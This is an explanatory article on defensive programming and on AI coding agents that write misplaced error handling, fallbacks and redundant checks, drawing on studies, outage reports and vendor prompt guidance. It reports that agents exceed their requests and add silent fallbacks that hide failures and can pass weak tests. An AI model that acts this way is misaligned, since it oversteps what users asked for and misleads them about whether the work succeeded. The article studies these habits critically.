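# Misplaced defensive checks in code written by AI agents

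## What defensive code is, and when it helps or harms

Defensive programming is the practice of writing software to handle things that might go wrong, such as a missing file, a malformed date or a database that does not respond. Defensive checks include tests for missing values, type checks, input validation and error handlers. Programmers have disagreed for decades about how many of these checks a program should contain. Coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code over many steps to complete a task, have revived the disagreement because many developers complain that agents check for impossible conditions and hide real errors. Judging that complaint requires some idea of what makes a good check, and most of the thinking on that predates language models.

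### A function that looks up a price

An online shop keeps its prices in a database. Its software contains a function, a named piece of code that other code can call to get a result, which looks up the price of one item. In the language Python it might read:

```python
def get_price(item_id):
    try:
        return database.query_price(item_id)
    except Exception:
        log("Could not read the price; using 0")
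        return 0
```

The checkout page calls this function with an item's number and gets a price back. On a normal day only the third line matters. But the query can fail, perhaps because the connection drops or because a programmer misspelled the name of a table. The database software then raises an exception, a signal that an operation failed. An exception travels up through the calling functions until one of them catches it or the program stops. The word `try` marks the code under guard, and `except` introduces the code that runs if an exception comes out of it. (Many languages write `catch` instead, hence the common name "try-catch".)

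The handler here writes to a log and returns 0. That 0 is a fallback, a substitute value for when the intended operation fails. The exception goes no further, which programmers call swallowing the exception. The checkout page receives the same 0 for a broken query as for a free item, so it charges the customer nothing. If the programmer deletes the handler, the exception reaches the checkout page, which can try again, refuse the sale or show an error. Failing fast means stopping visibly as soon as an assumption turns out to be false.

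Other defensive checks act before anything has failed. Validation tests data on arrival, for instance whether the item number is a whole number. A precondition is something the caller must guarantee before calling, and `get_price` might have the precondition that the number belongs to an item in the catalogue. If the checkout page took the number from the catalogue one line earlier, a second test inside `get_price` is a redundant check, because earlier code has already ruled the problem out. If the number came from a web address that a visitor typed, no code has tested it yet. A trust boundary separates these two cases. MITRE, the American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. Data crosses the line by passing validation.

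### The dispute over checking twice

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) argues that redundant checks do harm. Textbooks used to advise programmers to include as many checks as possible, even ones that repeat the caller's, reasoning that a useless check does no damage. Meyer's objection was that every check adds code that can itself go wrong, which invites further checks, until the useful work is hard to find in "oceans of error-checking code". Meyer proposed that each function carry an explicit contract, with a precondition stating what the caller must ensure and a postcondition stating what the function delivers in return. A given condition then goes either into the precondition or into a test inside the function, "but never in both".

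Callers must guarantee the condition, but Meyer pointed out that they can do so without testing it, so the check isn't simply repeated in every caller. A checkout page that has just read the number from the catalogue, for example, meets the precondition without a test. When callers do have to test, the right place for the check depends on how they would respond to a failure. If they would all respond the same way, the precondition is too strict and the routine should handle the case itself. The test belongs with the callers if their responses would differ, because the routine lacks the information to choose between them. Meyer's example is a general-purpose stack, a list from which programs take the most recent item first. When a program tries to take an item from an empty stack, the right response depends on what the program is doing, which the stack's code can't determine.

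Meyer also conceded that his argument has limits. Without a way to write contracts into the code, defensive programming "may be the only reasonable approach", and most languages in use today offer less support for contracts than Eiffel did. When several processors share data, a condition that the caller has tested can become false before the call goes through. A contract also binds only its parties, and a checkout page cannot guarantee that the database is up. Meyer's argument therefore counts against testing the item number again inside `get_price`, but it does not settle what to do about a failed query.

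The classic position on such failures comes from Erlang, a language developed for telephone switching. Armstrong (2003), in a doctoral thesis on fault-tolerant systems, summed up its philosophy in slogans that include "Let it crash" and "Do not program defensively". In one example from the thesis, a function turns the instruction names `load` and `store` into the codes 1 and 2. A defensive programmer would add a line for any other name, but the specification gives no code for a name such as `jump`, so the programmer would have to invent one. The sensible course is to stop, which Erlang does by itself when no line of the function matches. Armstrong (2003), in *defensive programming*, a message to an Erlang mailing list, described a programmer who had added such a line to a correct function and wondered in a comment what to do at that point. The added line printed an error message. Because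 printing in Erlang returns the value `ok`, the function then returned `ok` for invalid input, as if that were a proper result.

Letting a process crash is tolerable in Erlang because separate supervisor processes watch the workers, restart them when they fail and, if restarting does not help, attempt something simpler. A program without a supervisor crashes without recovering. Armstrong also considered it correct to catch an exception that the programmer foresaw and knows how to put right, as with a file that may not exist. He did not count such an exception as an error.

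Shore's *Fail Fast*, a column in IEEE Software, made a similar case for everyday programs, arguing that software that works around its errors fails later in ways that are hard to explain, while software that stops immediately ends up with fewer defects. The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Fail Fast, Fail Often* applies this idea to layered systems, where a low-level function that copies files might quietly retry for an hour before giving up. In *Good Software Doesn't Double Check*, the programmer BorisTheBrave points out that retries multiply across layers, so three attempts at each of two layers means nine failures before anyone hears of the problem. BorisTheBrave also recalls waiting an hour at a former job for a system to report that another one was not responding.

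Failing fast can irritate users. Shore (2005), in *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, published a letter from a reader, Dave Kipfer, about a settings file with several entries missing. A program that stops at the first missing entry makes the user fix it, run the program again and discover the next. Kipfer wanted a middle ground. An easy one is for the program to collect every missing entry and then stop. It still fails visibly, and it needs more checking code.

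The case for defensive programming is strongest at trust boundaries, and the two camps mostly agree there. Armstrong's own rule of thumb was to check inputs where they are "untrusted", at a human interface or where a program in another language supplies the data. Developers can't rely on a stranger's web browser to follow a contract. An attacker who finds an unguarded condition can also trigger it at will, so it isn't safe to ignore just because it rarely arises by accident. The camps still disagree about checks inside the program, and about what counts as inside when one company's systems supply data to each other.

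### What bad handlers did in five large systems

The best-known evidence on error handling in human-written code comes from *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014). The study took a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines (Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis). Of these failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or lost data. In 44 of the 48 (92%), a fault in the hardware, configuration or code produced an error that need not have been fatal, and the software explicitly signalled the error but then handled it incorrectly. Bad error handling contributed to only 25% of the milder failures.

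In all but one case the developers had checked for the error but responded to it badly. In 25% of the catastrophic failures the handler ignored the error or only logged it. In 8% it shut down the entire cluster of machines after catching a broader class of exceptions than the developer intended. In 2% it contained little more than a "TODO" comment, and one of those handlers took down a production cluster of 4,000 machines. The HBase case that Yuan and colleagues print looks a lot like `get_price`. HBase was splitting a large table region in two and had already removed the old region's record when the file system raised an exception. The handler logged "split failed" and continued. The new regions did not exist either, so the data was lost. The developers fixed the bug by adding a retry.

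Many of these mistakes were easy to find. Yuan and colleagues estimate that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. They also built a small tool that scans code for the crudest of these mistakes, such as empty error handlers. It found 121 new bugs in nine systems that already used other bug-finding tools.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased, because it contains only failures, and an error that a handler dealt with properly never becomes a failure report. HBase supplied 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures. Four of the five systems are written in Java, whose compiler forces programmers to catch many kinds of exception, which partly explains why unchecked errors were so rare. Python has no such rule, so missing checks may well be more common there. Still, the study is evidence against measuring a program's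 safety by its number of handlers, because safety also depends on what each handler does when it runs.

### One bad file, two ways to fail

On 18 November 2025, a faulty file crashed one version of a program at Cloudflare and made another version silently produce a wrong value. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. According to the account it published the same day (Cloudflare, 2025), every request passes through a proxy, and one module of the proxy scores how likely the request is to come from a bot. The module reads a list of traits, or "features", from a file that another Cloudflare system regenerates every five minutes. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that builds the file did not specify which database it meant, so it began to return duplicate rows, and the file grew past the module's limit of 200 features. The module normally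 used about 60.

Cloudflare was running both an old and a new version of the proxy. The new version compared the file with the limit and got an error that the code didn't handle. It called `unwrap`, a Rust method that returns the result of an operation or halts the program if there is none, so visitors saw error pages. The old version showed no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots would have turned away many real people. Core traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the failures began.

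The version that failed silently did less damage here, and during the outage Cloudflare moved two of its own services back to the old proxy for that reason. This is awkward for a strict fail-fast position, because the loud failure let a fault in bot scoring stop the delivery of web pages. The engineers also didn't find the cause of the loud failure right away. Good and bad versions of the file alternated for a while, the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers first suspected an attack.

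The module had an alternative to crashing or returning a wrong score. In its repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare wrote that the module should have fallen back on validated defaults and let traffic through with less precise scoring. By the time it finished the work in 2026, Cloudflare had decided to keep the last configuration known to be good, and if there is none, to decide case by case whether passing traffic with reduced functions is better than stopping it. Services must now also validate the state of the systems they depend on. The limit of 200 was in effect a precondition on the file, but the code producing the file did nothing to guarantee it. Cloudflare owned both that code and the module, yet it resolved to treat the boundary between them as a trust boundary and be as suspicious of its own generated files as it is of user input.

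### When a check is worth its cost

A short piece of arithmetic puts these cases on one scale. Let *p* be the chance that the bad condition arises on a given call, *L*₀ the loss if it arises and there is no check, and *L*₁ the loss if it arises and the check makes its response. Let *c* be the cost of having the check at all, whether or not it ever fires: running time, the effort of reading it, and the risk in a path that no one has tested. Without the check the expected loss is *pL*₀. With it, the expected loss is *pL*₁ + *c*. The check is worth adding when

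*p*(*L*₀ − *L*₁) > *c*.

Suppose the shop makes one million price lookups and one in 10,000 fails, so 100 fail in total. A crash costs $1 on average, since most customers try again and a few leave. A false price of 0 costs $80, the value of the goods that go out free. A third design retries each failed lookup once and crashes if the retry also fails. Nine in ten retries succeed.

| Response to a failed query | Average loss per failure | Loss over one million lookups |
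|---|---|---|
| No handler, so the request crashes | $1.00 | $100 |
| Handler returns 0 | $80.00 | $8,000 |
| Handler retries once, then lets the exception through | $0.10 | $10 |

For the handler that returns 0, *p*(*L*₀ − *L*₁) is 0.0001 × (1 − 80), or −$0.0079 per lookup. Over the million lookups, the shop is $7,900 worse off than with no handler, even if *c* is zero and the code costs nothing to write, run or read. Lowering *c* cannot make a check worthwhile if its response is worse than the failure it replaces. The retry saves $90, so it is worth having if its full cost over the same million lookups stays below that. An engineer's time to write and review it could cost $90 or more, though a busy shop would earn that back over the following months.

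A redundant check, as in Meyer's case, has *p* = 0, so the left side is zero and any downside makes the check a net loss. Erlang's supervisors reduce *L*₀ by limiting the damage from a crash, which removes much of the reason to check inside the worker. At Cloudflare, *L*₀ was enormous because one module's crash stopped everything around it, and even a poor response was better than none. Programmers with different systems in mind can therefore give opposite advice and both be right about their own code. In practice nobody knows *p* or the losses exactly, but an honest guess at which of *L*₀ and *L*₁ is larger is often enough to decide.

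Badly placed checks do harm in three distinct ways, and a study that measures one of them can easily miss the others.

The harm in `get_price` and in the HBase split is hidden failure. The operation failed, the program kept running, and the people who could have fixed the problem found out late or from a customer. In the rule, this harm is a high *L*₁. Logging the error reduces this harm only if somebody reads the log, and in the failures that Yuan and colleagues reproduced, the median run printed 824 log messages.

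A check can also change what the program does, with or without a failure. Suppose a programmer adds a line to `get_price` that raises an exception when the price is "empty". A common way of writing that test in Python treats 0 as empty, so the shop can no longer give away a free sample, even though its price of 0 is valid. An over-broad handler does similar damage. In one HDFS failure from the study, a handler meant to shut a machine down only when software versions did not match caught every exception, and a passing glitch brought down the whole cluster. Damage on valid data belongs in *c*, because it occurs even when the bad condition never arises.

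Defensive checks can also slow down both the program and code review. One test for a missing value takes a tiny fraction of a second, which matters only in code that runs millions of times. The effect on readers is usually larger, because anyone who meets a redundant check has to work out whether the condition can really occur, and the check itself implies that it can. BorisTheBrave adds that repeated checks become inconsistent as a program changes, so that one function comes to accept what another rejects. He proposes establishing a fact once, through strict types or an enforced rule, and relying on it afterwards.

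Untested protective code is a related risk, and it contributed to another Cloudflare outage on 5 December 2025. Cloudflare (2025) reported that engineers used a kill switch, which quickly disables a misbehaving rule, on a type of rule to which they had never applied it. The switch skipped the rule correctly, but later code tried to read a result that did not exist, without first checking for it. The outage lasted roughly 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare serves. The bug had been in the code for years. Cloudflare's replacement code, written in Rust, did not have it, and the company noted that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of error, which gives the protection without a handwritten check.

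### Coding agents and scoring by tests

A coding agent starts from a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report. It searches the project's files, edits them, runs commands, reads the output and repeats until it has a patch, a set of changes to the code. Researchers usually evaluate such agents by running tests on the patch. SWE-bench, a benchmark that researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released in 2023, established this approach. Its tasks are real problems that people reported in twelve open-source Python projects and that the projects' developers then fixed. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the developer patch (the change the human developers made) and pass after it, along with tests that passed both before and after. A task counts as resolved only if all these tests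 pass, and the agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened for fairness. Model developers use tests in much the same way during training, as a source of reward.

This kind of scoring measures only the behavior that the tests trigger. If the database query succeeds in every test, `get_price` scores the same with or without its handler, and adding ten redundant checks would not lower the score. If the agent has misspelled the table name, a test that expects a price of $20 fails either way. But a weaker test that only checks whether the checkout page loads passes if the handler returns 0 and fails if the exception gets through.

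## What developers and model makers report

Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, made the best-known version of the complaint in an October post on X, writing that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely the exception. A second post showed a function for dividing one number by another that was full of precautions, and amused readers quoted one of its messages, "Division succeeded without known trauma". One reader asked to see the prompt and another suspected sarcasm, so it is safer to treat the function as an exaggeration than as a typical example of generated code.

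The replies were mostly sympathetic. One described models that replace unexpected values with fake ones so that a function can never fail. But another developer was pleased with the defensive TypeScript that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was writing, after a "bonanza of swallowed exceptions" from earlier models. People who complain about defensive code tend not to distinguish the kind this developer liked from swallowed exceptions.

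### Five patterns

Most of the complaints concern one of five patterns. The examples are in Python and mostly return to the online shop.

A broad catch handles every kind of exception when the programmer had only one in mind.

```python
try: total = add_up(basket)
except Exception: show("Your basket is empty")
```

If `add_up` contains a misspelled name, a customer with a full basket reads that it is empty.

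The crudest way to swallow an exception is with `pass`, which in Python means "do nothing".

```python
try: save(order)
except OSError: pass
```

This catch covers only operating-system errors, such as a full disk. When one occurs, the shop still loses the order and thanks the customer for placing it.

An invented default fills in a value that the program does not have.

```python
country = order.get("country", "US")
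tax = tax_rate(country)
```

Here `get` returns its second argument if the order has no country, so the shop applies American tax to an order that may have come from Norway.

A redundant attribute or null test checks needlessly that something exists. (Null is the value that stands for "nothing here".)

```python
order = Order(customer=buyer)
if hasattr(order, "customer"): send_receipt(order.customer)
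```

`hasattr` checks whether an object has a field with a given name, and the line above has just created that field. If a programmer later renames the field and overlooks this check, the shop's program will silently stop sending receipts instead of crashing on the next order.

A second code path does the job in a simpler way if the first method fails.

```python
try: groups = cluster_by_links(pages)
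except ClusteringError: groups = group_by_first_letter(pages)
```

The patterns often occur together, as in `get_price`, where one handler has a broad catch, a swallowed exception and an invented default. Most of them are right in some programs. A shop that sells only in the United States can safely assume the country, and `pass` is a sensible response when a program tries to delete a temporary file that has already gone. Even the `hasattr` test would make sense if some orders had no customer. Whether a pattern is right nearly always depends on code outside the two lines.

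### Fallbacks, stacked checks and missing invariants

In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, the software engineer Goedecke draws on experience with Claude Code, Codex and Copilot to describe how agents add a second code path in case the first one fails. Goedecke had asked Codex to group the pages of a wiki by topic. A natural tool for this is the Louvain method, which looks for groups of pages that link to one another more than to the rest. Goedecke writes that an agent given such a task will usually add a cruder fallback, such as grouping page names alphabetically. The user sees groups either way and may not know which method produced them. Goedecke reports that agents also add hard-coded answers as fallbacks in programs that call an AI model, placeholder data in programs that fetch data from another service, and basic keyword checks in spam detectors.

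Goedecke finds fallbacks in production code annoying but easy to remove before submitting a change. They do more damage in prototypes, because people trying out an idea run the code and look at the result without reading every line. Suppose the Louvain method puts 90% of pages in a sensible group, the fallback to alphabetical grouping manages 30%, and a bug makes the Louvain code fail on half of the test wikis. The average score is then 60%, so the developer concludes that the method is mediocre and drops it. Without the fallback, a crash would have exposed the bug on the first run. Cloudflare wanted a fallback because its customers needed their web pages whatever happened to the bot score, but a prototype has no customers yet, and its developer mainly needs to know whether the idea works.

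BorisTheBrave gives an example of a single line that checks whether the settings file has a `config` section, whether that section has a `height`, and whether the height is a whole number. If the program carries on when a check fails, the user's setting has no effect, and the user can't tell whether the section is missing, the entry is misspelled or the height was typed as text. BorisTheBrave thinks agents focus too narrowly on the immediate problem, particularly when a user pastes in an error message without thinking about what the program should do. The quickest way to make the message go away is to wrap the failing function in a handler or a retry. Agents also leave behind code that parses the same text twice and handlers that only log an exception and raise it again.

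Developers who review agents' changes also object that agents write error handling too early. An agent may build a feature one layer at a time, from the database up to the screen, and write error handling for each layer before the feature has run once. At that stage, nobody knows which errors will occur or what the user should see when they do. In a large change, sorting through these handlers can take up the time reviewers need for the feature itself.

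The most developed version of the complaint is about design. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher (2026), who created the widely used Python web framework Flask, argues that models notice a local failure and add a local defense where the program needed an invariant, a condition that the code keeps true everywhere. Suppose an item without a price reached a shop's checkout page. An agent might add a test for missing prices there, another in the invoice code and a third in the sales report. Ronacher would rather change the catalogue so that it cannot store an item without a price, which would make all three tests unnecessary. In Ronacher's experience, models rarely write code this way without a lot of steering, and even when they do, they keep handling the error that can no longer happen.

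Ronacher worries about loops, in which an outer program keeps sending an agent back to work until an automatic check passes. If every round adds one more small defense, the code looks sturdier but people understand it less. Ronacher saw very little improvement by June 2026 and judged, "at least for my taste", that hands-off tools such as Claude Code were producing worse code than the previous autumn. The models were newer by then, but they were also working alone for half an hour or more where a person used to step in, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Ronacher does not object to using loops for translating existing code into another language, performance experiments or security scans.

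These experienced programmers describe much the same problem. Several also blame reinforcement learning, though none offers evidence from inside a training run. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because they read one another. Ronacher quotes Karpathy's phrase, and Goedecke cites a Reddit thread that already contained both the complaint and the explanation.

### Instructions from Anthropic and OpenAI

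Anthropic and OpenAI both publish instructions that developers can paste into a model's prompt, including some on error handling. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer by adding extra files, unnecessary abstractions and unrequested flexibility. Its sample prompt includes the line "Don't add error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen." It also tells the model to trust internal code and validate only at the system's boundaries, such as user input and outside services, which is close to Armstrong's rule of thumb. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* repeats the advice almost word for word for a newer model, as a remedy for unrequested tidying when the user has turned up the "effort" setting, which controls how much work the model puts into a task.

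OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes a full recommended prompt with a rule headed "Tight error handling". Under this rule, the model should not add broad catches, silent defaults or "success-shaped fallbacks", and should pass errors on or make them visible. It also should not return early on invalid input without logging it in the project's usual way.

The two companies' rules target different harms. Anthropic's rule covers only conditions that cannot arise. A database query can fail, so an agent could obey the rule and still write `get_price` with its fallback of 0. OpenAI's rule forbids that handler but not the needless `hasattr` test. OpenAI's prompt also has an instruction that can conflict with its rule, which tells the model to make reasonable assumptions when details are missing and complete a working version. An agent that lacks the password for an outside service could take that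 as a reason to fill in placeholder data.

A company is unlikely to write such a rule unless somebody there has seen the behavior, so the guidance supports the developers' basic claim, though it doesn't show how often the behavior occurs. Anthropic mentions defensive checks only in its remedy, not in its description of the problem. Neither company reports how much error handling its models write with and without the instruction. Goedecke passes on a claim that users can prevent the behavior by repeating "DO NOT WRITE FALLBACK CODE" several times in the prompt, which suggests that saying it once may not be reliable.

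Among OpenAI's more recent guides, *Using GPT-5.6* has no rule about error handling, and *Using GPT-6* warns instead that the model may run broader tests than a small task needs. Newer models may add fewer unnecessary checks, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also been shortening their prompts for other reasons. OpenAI found in a sample of internal runs that leaner prompts raised coding-agent scores by roughly 10–15%. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company cut more than 80% of the built-in prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newer models and saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Neither company explains what its evaluations measure, and if they rely on tests, they would miss redundant checks.

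One of the new instructions in Claude Code is to write code that reads like the code around it. This should discourage needless checks in a tidy project, but it might well encourage more of them where earlier agents have already left many.

### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

A much larger body of evidence comes from conversations in which developers correct their agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Some developers used an agent in a code editor and others used one from the command line. All had chosen to make their logs public.

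Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and counted only those in which the developer objected or corrected the agent in the conversation. The language model GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes. A second pass removed those the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4 then labeled each episode with what went wrong and why. Its labels for what went wrong matched the answer experts had agreed on 84% of the time, and its labels for the cause did so 72% of the time.

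Most commonly, the agent broke an explicit instruction (38.33% of episodes). In 10.20%, or about 1,640 episodes, the agent went beyond the request. Typically it took a question as permission to edit the code, or it added infrastructure and design changes to a narrow task. One developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape, and the agent changed the format of the whole presentation, though the developer had wanted it in landscape.

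Tang and colleagues attribute 66.99% of these episodes to "scope overreach", but this cause is nearly the same as the symptom it is meant to explain. They define the symptom as taking actions beyond the stated scope and the cause as expanding the scope beyond what the developer requested.

Tang and colleagues have no separate category for defensive code. It clearly appears only once, in an example where an agent added edge-case checks for data that the program had already validated, although the developer had asked for minimal code. They file that example under broken instructions, in a small group of episodes where the agent's default habits overrode an explicit preference. The group contains roughly 300 episodes, or 4.91% of the broken-instruction episodes, and also includes agents that refused to use a model they had not heard of or wrongly believed they could not take a screenshot. Other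 complaints about defensive code could be under overreach or faulty code, so the 10.20% can't serve as an estimate of how common the habit is, or even as an upper limit.

The count of overreach episodes depends heavily on the requirement that a developer object. The second pass rejected about 2,060 episodes in which GPT-5.4 had criticized an unrequested action but the developer showed no dissatisfaction. That is more than all the overreach episodes that Tang and colleagues kept. Some of those developers may have been happy with the extra work, and others may have deleted it themselves or never noticed it. Swallowed exceptions are especially easy to miss because the code hides the failure, which may come to light weeks later, so the developer can't complain about it in the conversation.

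Over the period, developers objected less often per message, and a shrinking share of their objections were about overreach. This doesn't contradict Ronacher's impression that the code was getting worse, because Ronacher was describing agents that run unattended for a long time, and Tang and colleagues can only count objections from developers who are watching the agent.

The posts and sessions leave little doubt that agents write misplaced defensive checks, and the examples are specific enough for a programmer to recognize the pattern. They cannot be used to estimate how common it is, because people don't post about error handlers that were right, and a conversation seldom shows why a model wrote a particular line. To measure the rate, researchers have to count the checks in code selected without regard to whether anyone found it annoying.

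## Counts of checks in generated code: too few and too many

Since 2023, researchers have counted the error handling and validation in generated code, and their results seem to contradict each other. Some find that models leave out checks a careful developer would write, while others find more handlers than in human code, and worse ones. Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose the online shop's code has 100 places where a programmer could put a defensive check, and 40 of them need one. A model writes 40 checks but spreads them badly:

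| | Model writes a check | Model writes no check |
|---|---|---|
| Check needed (40 places) | 20 | 20 |
| Check not needed (60 places) | 20 | 40 |

A good developer might also write 40 checks, 36 of them where they are needed and 4 elsewhere. A researcher who only counts checks sees no difference between the model's code and the developer's. One who looks for missing checks finds 20 in the model's code and 4 in the developer's, and reports that AI writes too little defensive code. One who looks for redundant checks finds the same numbers and reports that AI writes too much. The table also doesn't show what a check does when it fires, and a handler in the right place still does harm if it returns a price of 0.

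### Missing checks in earlier models

Ren, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *From Misuse to Mastery*, gave ChatGPT 92 Java exercises from a tutorial website, chosen because they might raise exceptions. Two of the researchers read the resulting programs and found that 81 (88.04%) did not handle at least one possible exception. Four programs handled an exception wrongly, for instance by catching the wrong type. Another five showed "abuse of try-catch", using a handler where an ordinary test would do or where nothing exceptional was happening. The other two were good.

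Ren and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt, from a vague warning to the exact conditions that trigger each exception:

| Instruction | Incomplete handling | Wrong handling | Abuse of try-catch | Good practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Pay attention to potential exceptions | 35 | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Name of the exception | 4 | 0 | 41 | 47 |
| Name and exact conditions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 89 |

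The vague warning more than halved the omissions but quadrupled the abuse of try-catch. ChatGPT stopped misplacing handlers only when the prompt stated what could go wrong and when. Some of the additional abuse may have been present before the warning but not counted, because each program got one label and incomplete handling took priority. A program that both missed an exception and misused a handler counted only as incomplete.

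The standard was also demanding. In the study's main example, a program reads and changes items in a Java list called a Vector. If the requested position does not exist, Java's library raises an exception. The solution that Ren and colleagues count as good practice tests the position first and raises the same exception itself. The caller receives the same exception either way, so a programmer who shares Meyer's dislike of double checking would leave the test out. Some of the 81 "incomplete" programs may have been failing fast by letting the library raise the exception.

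A year later, Chong, Yao and Neamtiu compared C code written by GPT-4o and by human programmers in *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (2024). C leaves most safety checks to the programmer. The tasks were 202 puzzles from the practice site LeetCode and 18 standard components, such as queues, search trees and encryption routines. In one component, which builds a graph (a structure of linked points), the human version stops if the number of points is negative or the computer cannot supply the memory, but GPT-4o's version checks for neither. Chong and colleagues describe the model's output as "bare-bones code that lacks defensive programming constructs".

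The graph example fits that description, but the totals give weaker support to the claim that the code is less safe. A static analyzer, which looks for faults in code without running it, raised 128 warnings about GPT-4o's code and 116 about the human code. GPT-4o's code had 20 more warnings about memory requests whose size could overflow (81 against 61), but 8 fewer warnings of all other kinds (47 against 55).

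Chong and colleagues also tested 15 of the components by fuzzing, which means running code on many altered inputs. A bug kept them from fuzzing three of the human programs, so GPT-4o and the humans can be compared on only 12 components. On those 12, GPT-4o's code had 334 distinct crashes and the human code had 364, but GPT-4o's code froze more often (11 times against 6). The reported total of 451 crashes for GPT-4o covers all 15 components.

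The LeetCode puzzles pose another difficulty because they state limits on their inputs, which amount to a precondition. Chong and colleagues show an example in which the human validated the inputs and GPT-4o assumed they were valid. GPT-4o's assumption was correct there, but it would be dangerous in a program that takes its input from strangers.

*Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, March 2025) used more realistic tasks. It had four small open models write their own versions of 230 Java functions from real open-source projects. The models were two sizes each of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, with between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. Of the code that compiled, 43.1% was less robust than the developers' version, 42.9% was equally robust and 14.1% was more robust.

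These percentages depend on an odd measure. Li and colleagues collect the elementary conditions in each function, such as `x > 5`, from its `if` statements and loops. Let *A* be the set of conditions in the generated function and *B* the set in the developers' function. The score is

(|*A* ∩ *B*| + |*A* \ *B*|) / |*B*| − 1,

where the first term counts the conditions that both versions share and the second counts those that only the model wrote. Together these make up all of *A*, so the score reduces to |*A*| / |*B*| − 1. A function is "less robust" if it contains fewer conditions than the developers' function, whatever the conditions test. If the developers test for a missing list and an empty list, and the model tests for two things that can never happen, the two functions score as equally robust. Ordinary program logic, such as the condition that ends a loop, counts too.

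Li and colleagues also inspected 400 of the low-scoring functions by hand, which gives better evidence. About 90% of the problems they found were missing conditions, most often a null check, and 70% occurred in the function's first line, where programmers usually validate inputs. But the inspectors started from the view that good code "should check input variables for null pointers as much as possible", which is close to the textbook advice that Meyer objected to.

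In 69% of the places where a check was missing, "if" was among the model's three most likely next words. Li and colleagues therefore built a tool that makes "if" the first choice whenever it is in the top three. The tool raised the smaller Qwen model's average from 1.97 conditions per function to 5.40, compared with 2.03 for the developers. The share of the developers' own conditions that appeared in the model's code rose only from 42% to 50%, and the share of tasks that passed their tests fell from 39.1% to 37.0%. The model was mostly adding conditions that the developers had not thought necessary, and each of these counted as an improvement in the robustness score.

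### Newer models and the remaining gaps

The models in these three studies are old or small, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that omissions become rarer as models improve. They found that 45.8% of the smaller Qwen model's functions were "less robust", compared with 33.9% of the larger model's.

By 2025, larger models were writing much longer programs. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler of Sonar, which sells code-analysis software, gave five models the same 4,442 Java tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 370,816 lines and GPT-4o wrote 209,994. The researchers suggest that Sonnet 4 writes code for many edge cases and adds needless complexity when it fails to identify which ones matter. They did not test this explanation or compare the models' code with human code.

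The same study found both kinds of mistake in Sonnet 4's code. Exception handling accounted for 16.75% of the bugs that Sonar's analyzer found there, and problems with null and other data values accounted for another 7.89%. The exception bugs included handlers that catch too much and then do nothing useful. In GPT-4o's code, the shares were 11.60% and 8.89%.

Missing checks still turn up in more recent work. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) asked models to reproduce real changes to open-source projects. An analyzer found 159 issues in GPT-4o's versions, 160% more than in the developers'. These included uses of null values that could crash the program, but the largest group was unsafe conversions between data types. Qwen3-Coder had 13.1% fewer issues than the developers, but 44 of its changes were empty or incomplete, which left less code for the analyzer to check. GPT-4o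 dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

### CodeRabbit's finding and its reversal

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) counted missing checks and found that gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project), because AI code "often omits null checks, early returns, guardrails". A month later, in January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* cited CodeRabbit's research but reversed the finding, saying that AI-written pull requests were "almost twice as likely to check for errors and exceptions", which seems to confirm the developers' complaints.

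CodeRabbit sponsored the Stack Overflow article, which refers to the company as "we", so the article isn't independent of the original report. The discrepancy is most likely an error in retelling. The article also misreports the study's 470 pull requests as 470 repositories. The original report advises developers to prompt explicitly for guardrails, which would be strange advice if AI code already had twice as many.

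The report is at best moderate evidence of too few checks. CodeRabbit compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not, and it acknowledges that some of the 150 may also contain AI-written code. It counted problems per pull request, not per line, so a group with longer pull requests will tend to have more problems of every kind. Someone also has to judge whether a check is missing, which is partly a matter of opinion. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, and the report ends by recommending its product.

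### Handlers that hide failures

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) provides the best support for the complaint about swallowed exceptions. It describes a scanner for code that fails quietly. A typical target is a function that tries to save data, catches any exception, logs a warning and returns the status "ok". The scanner has 15 checks for such patterns, of which 13 run automatically and 2 need a human.

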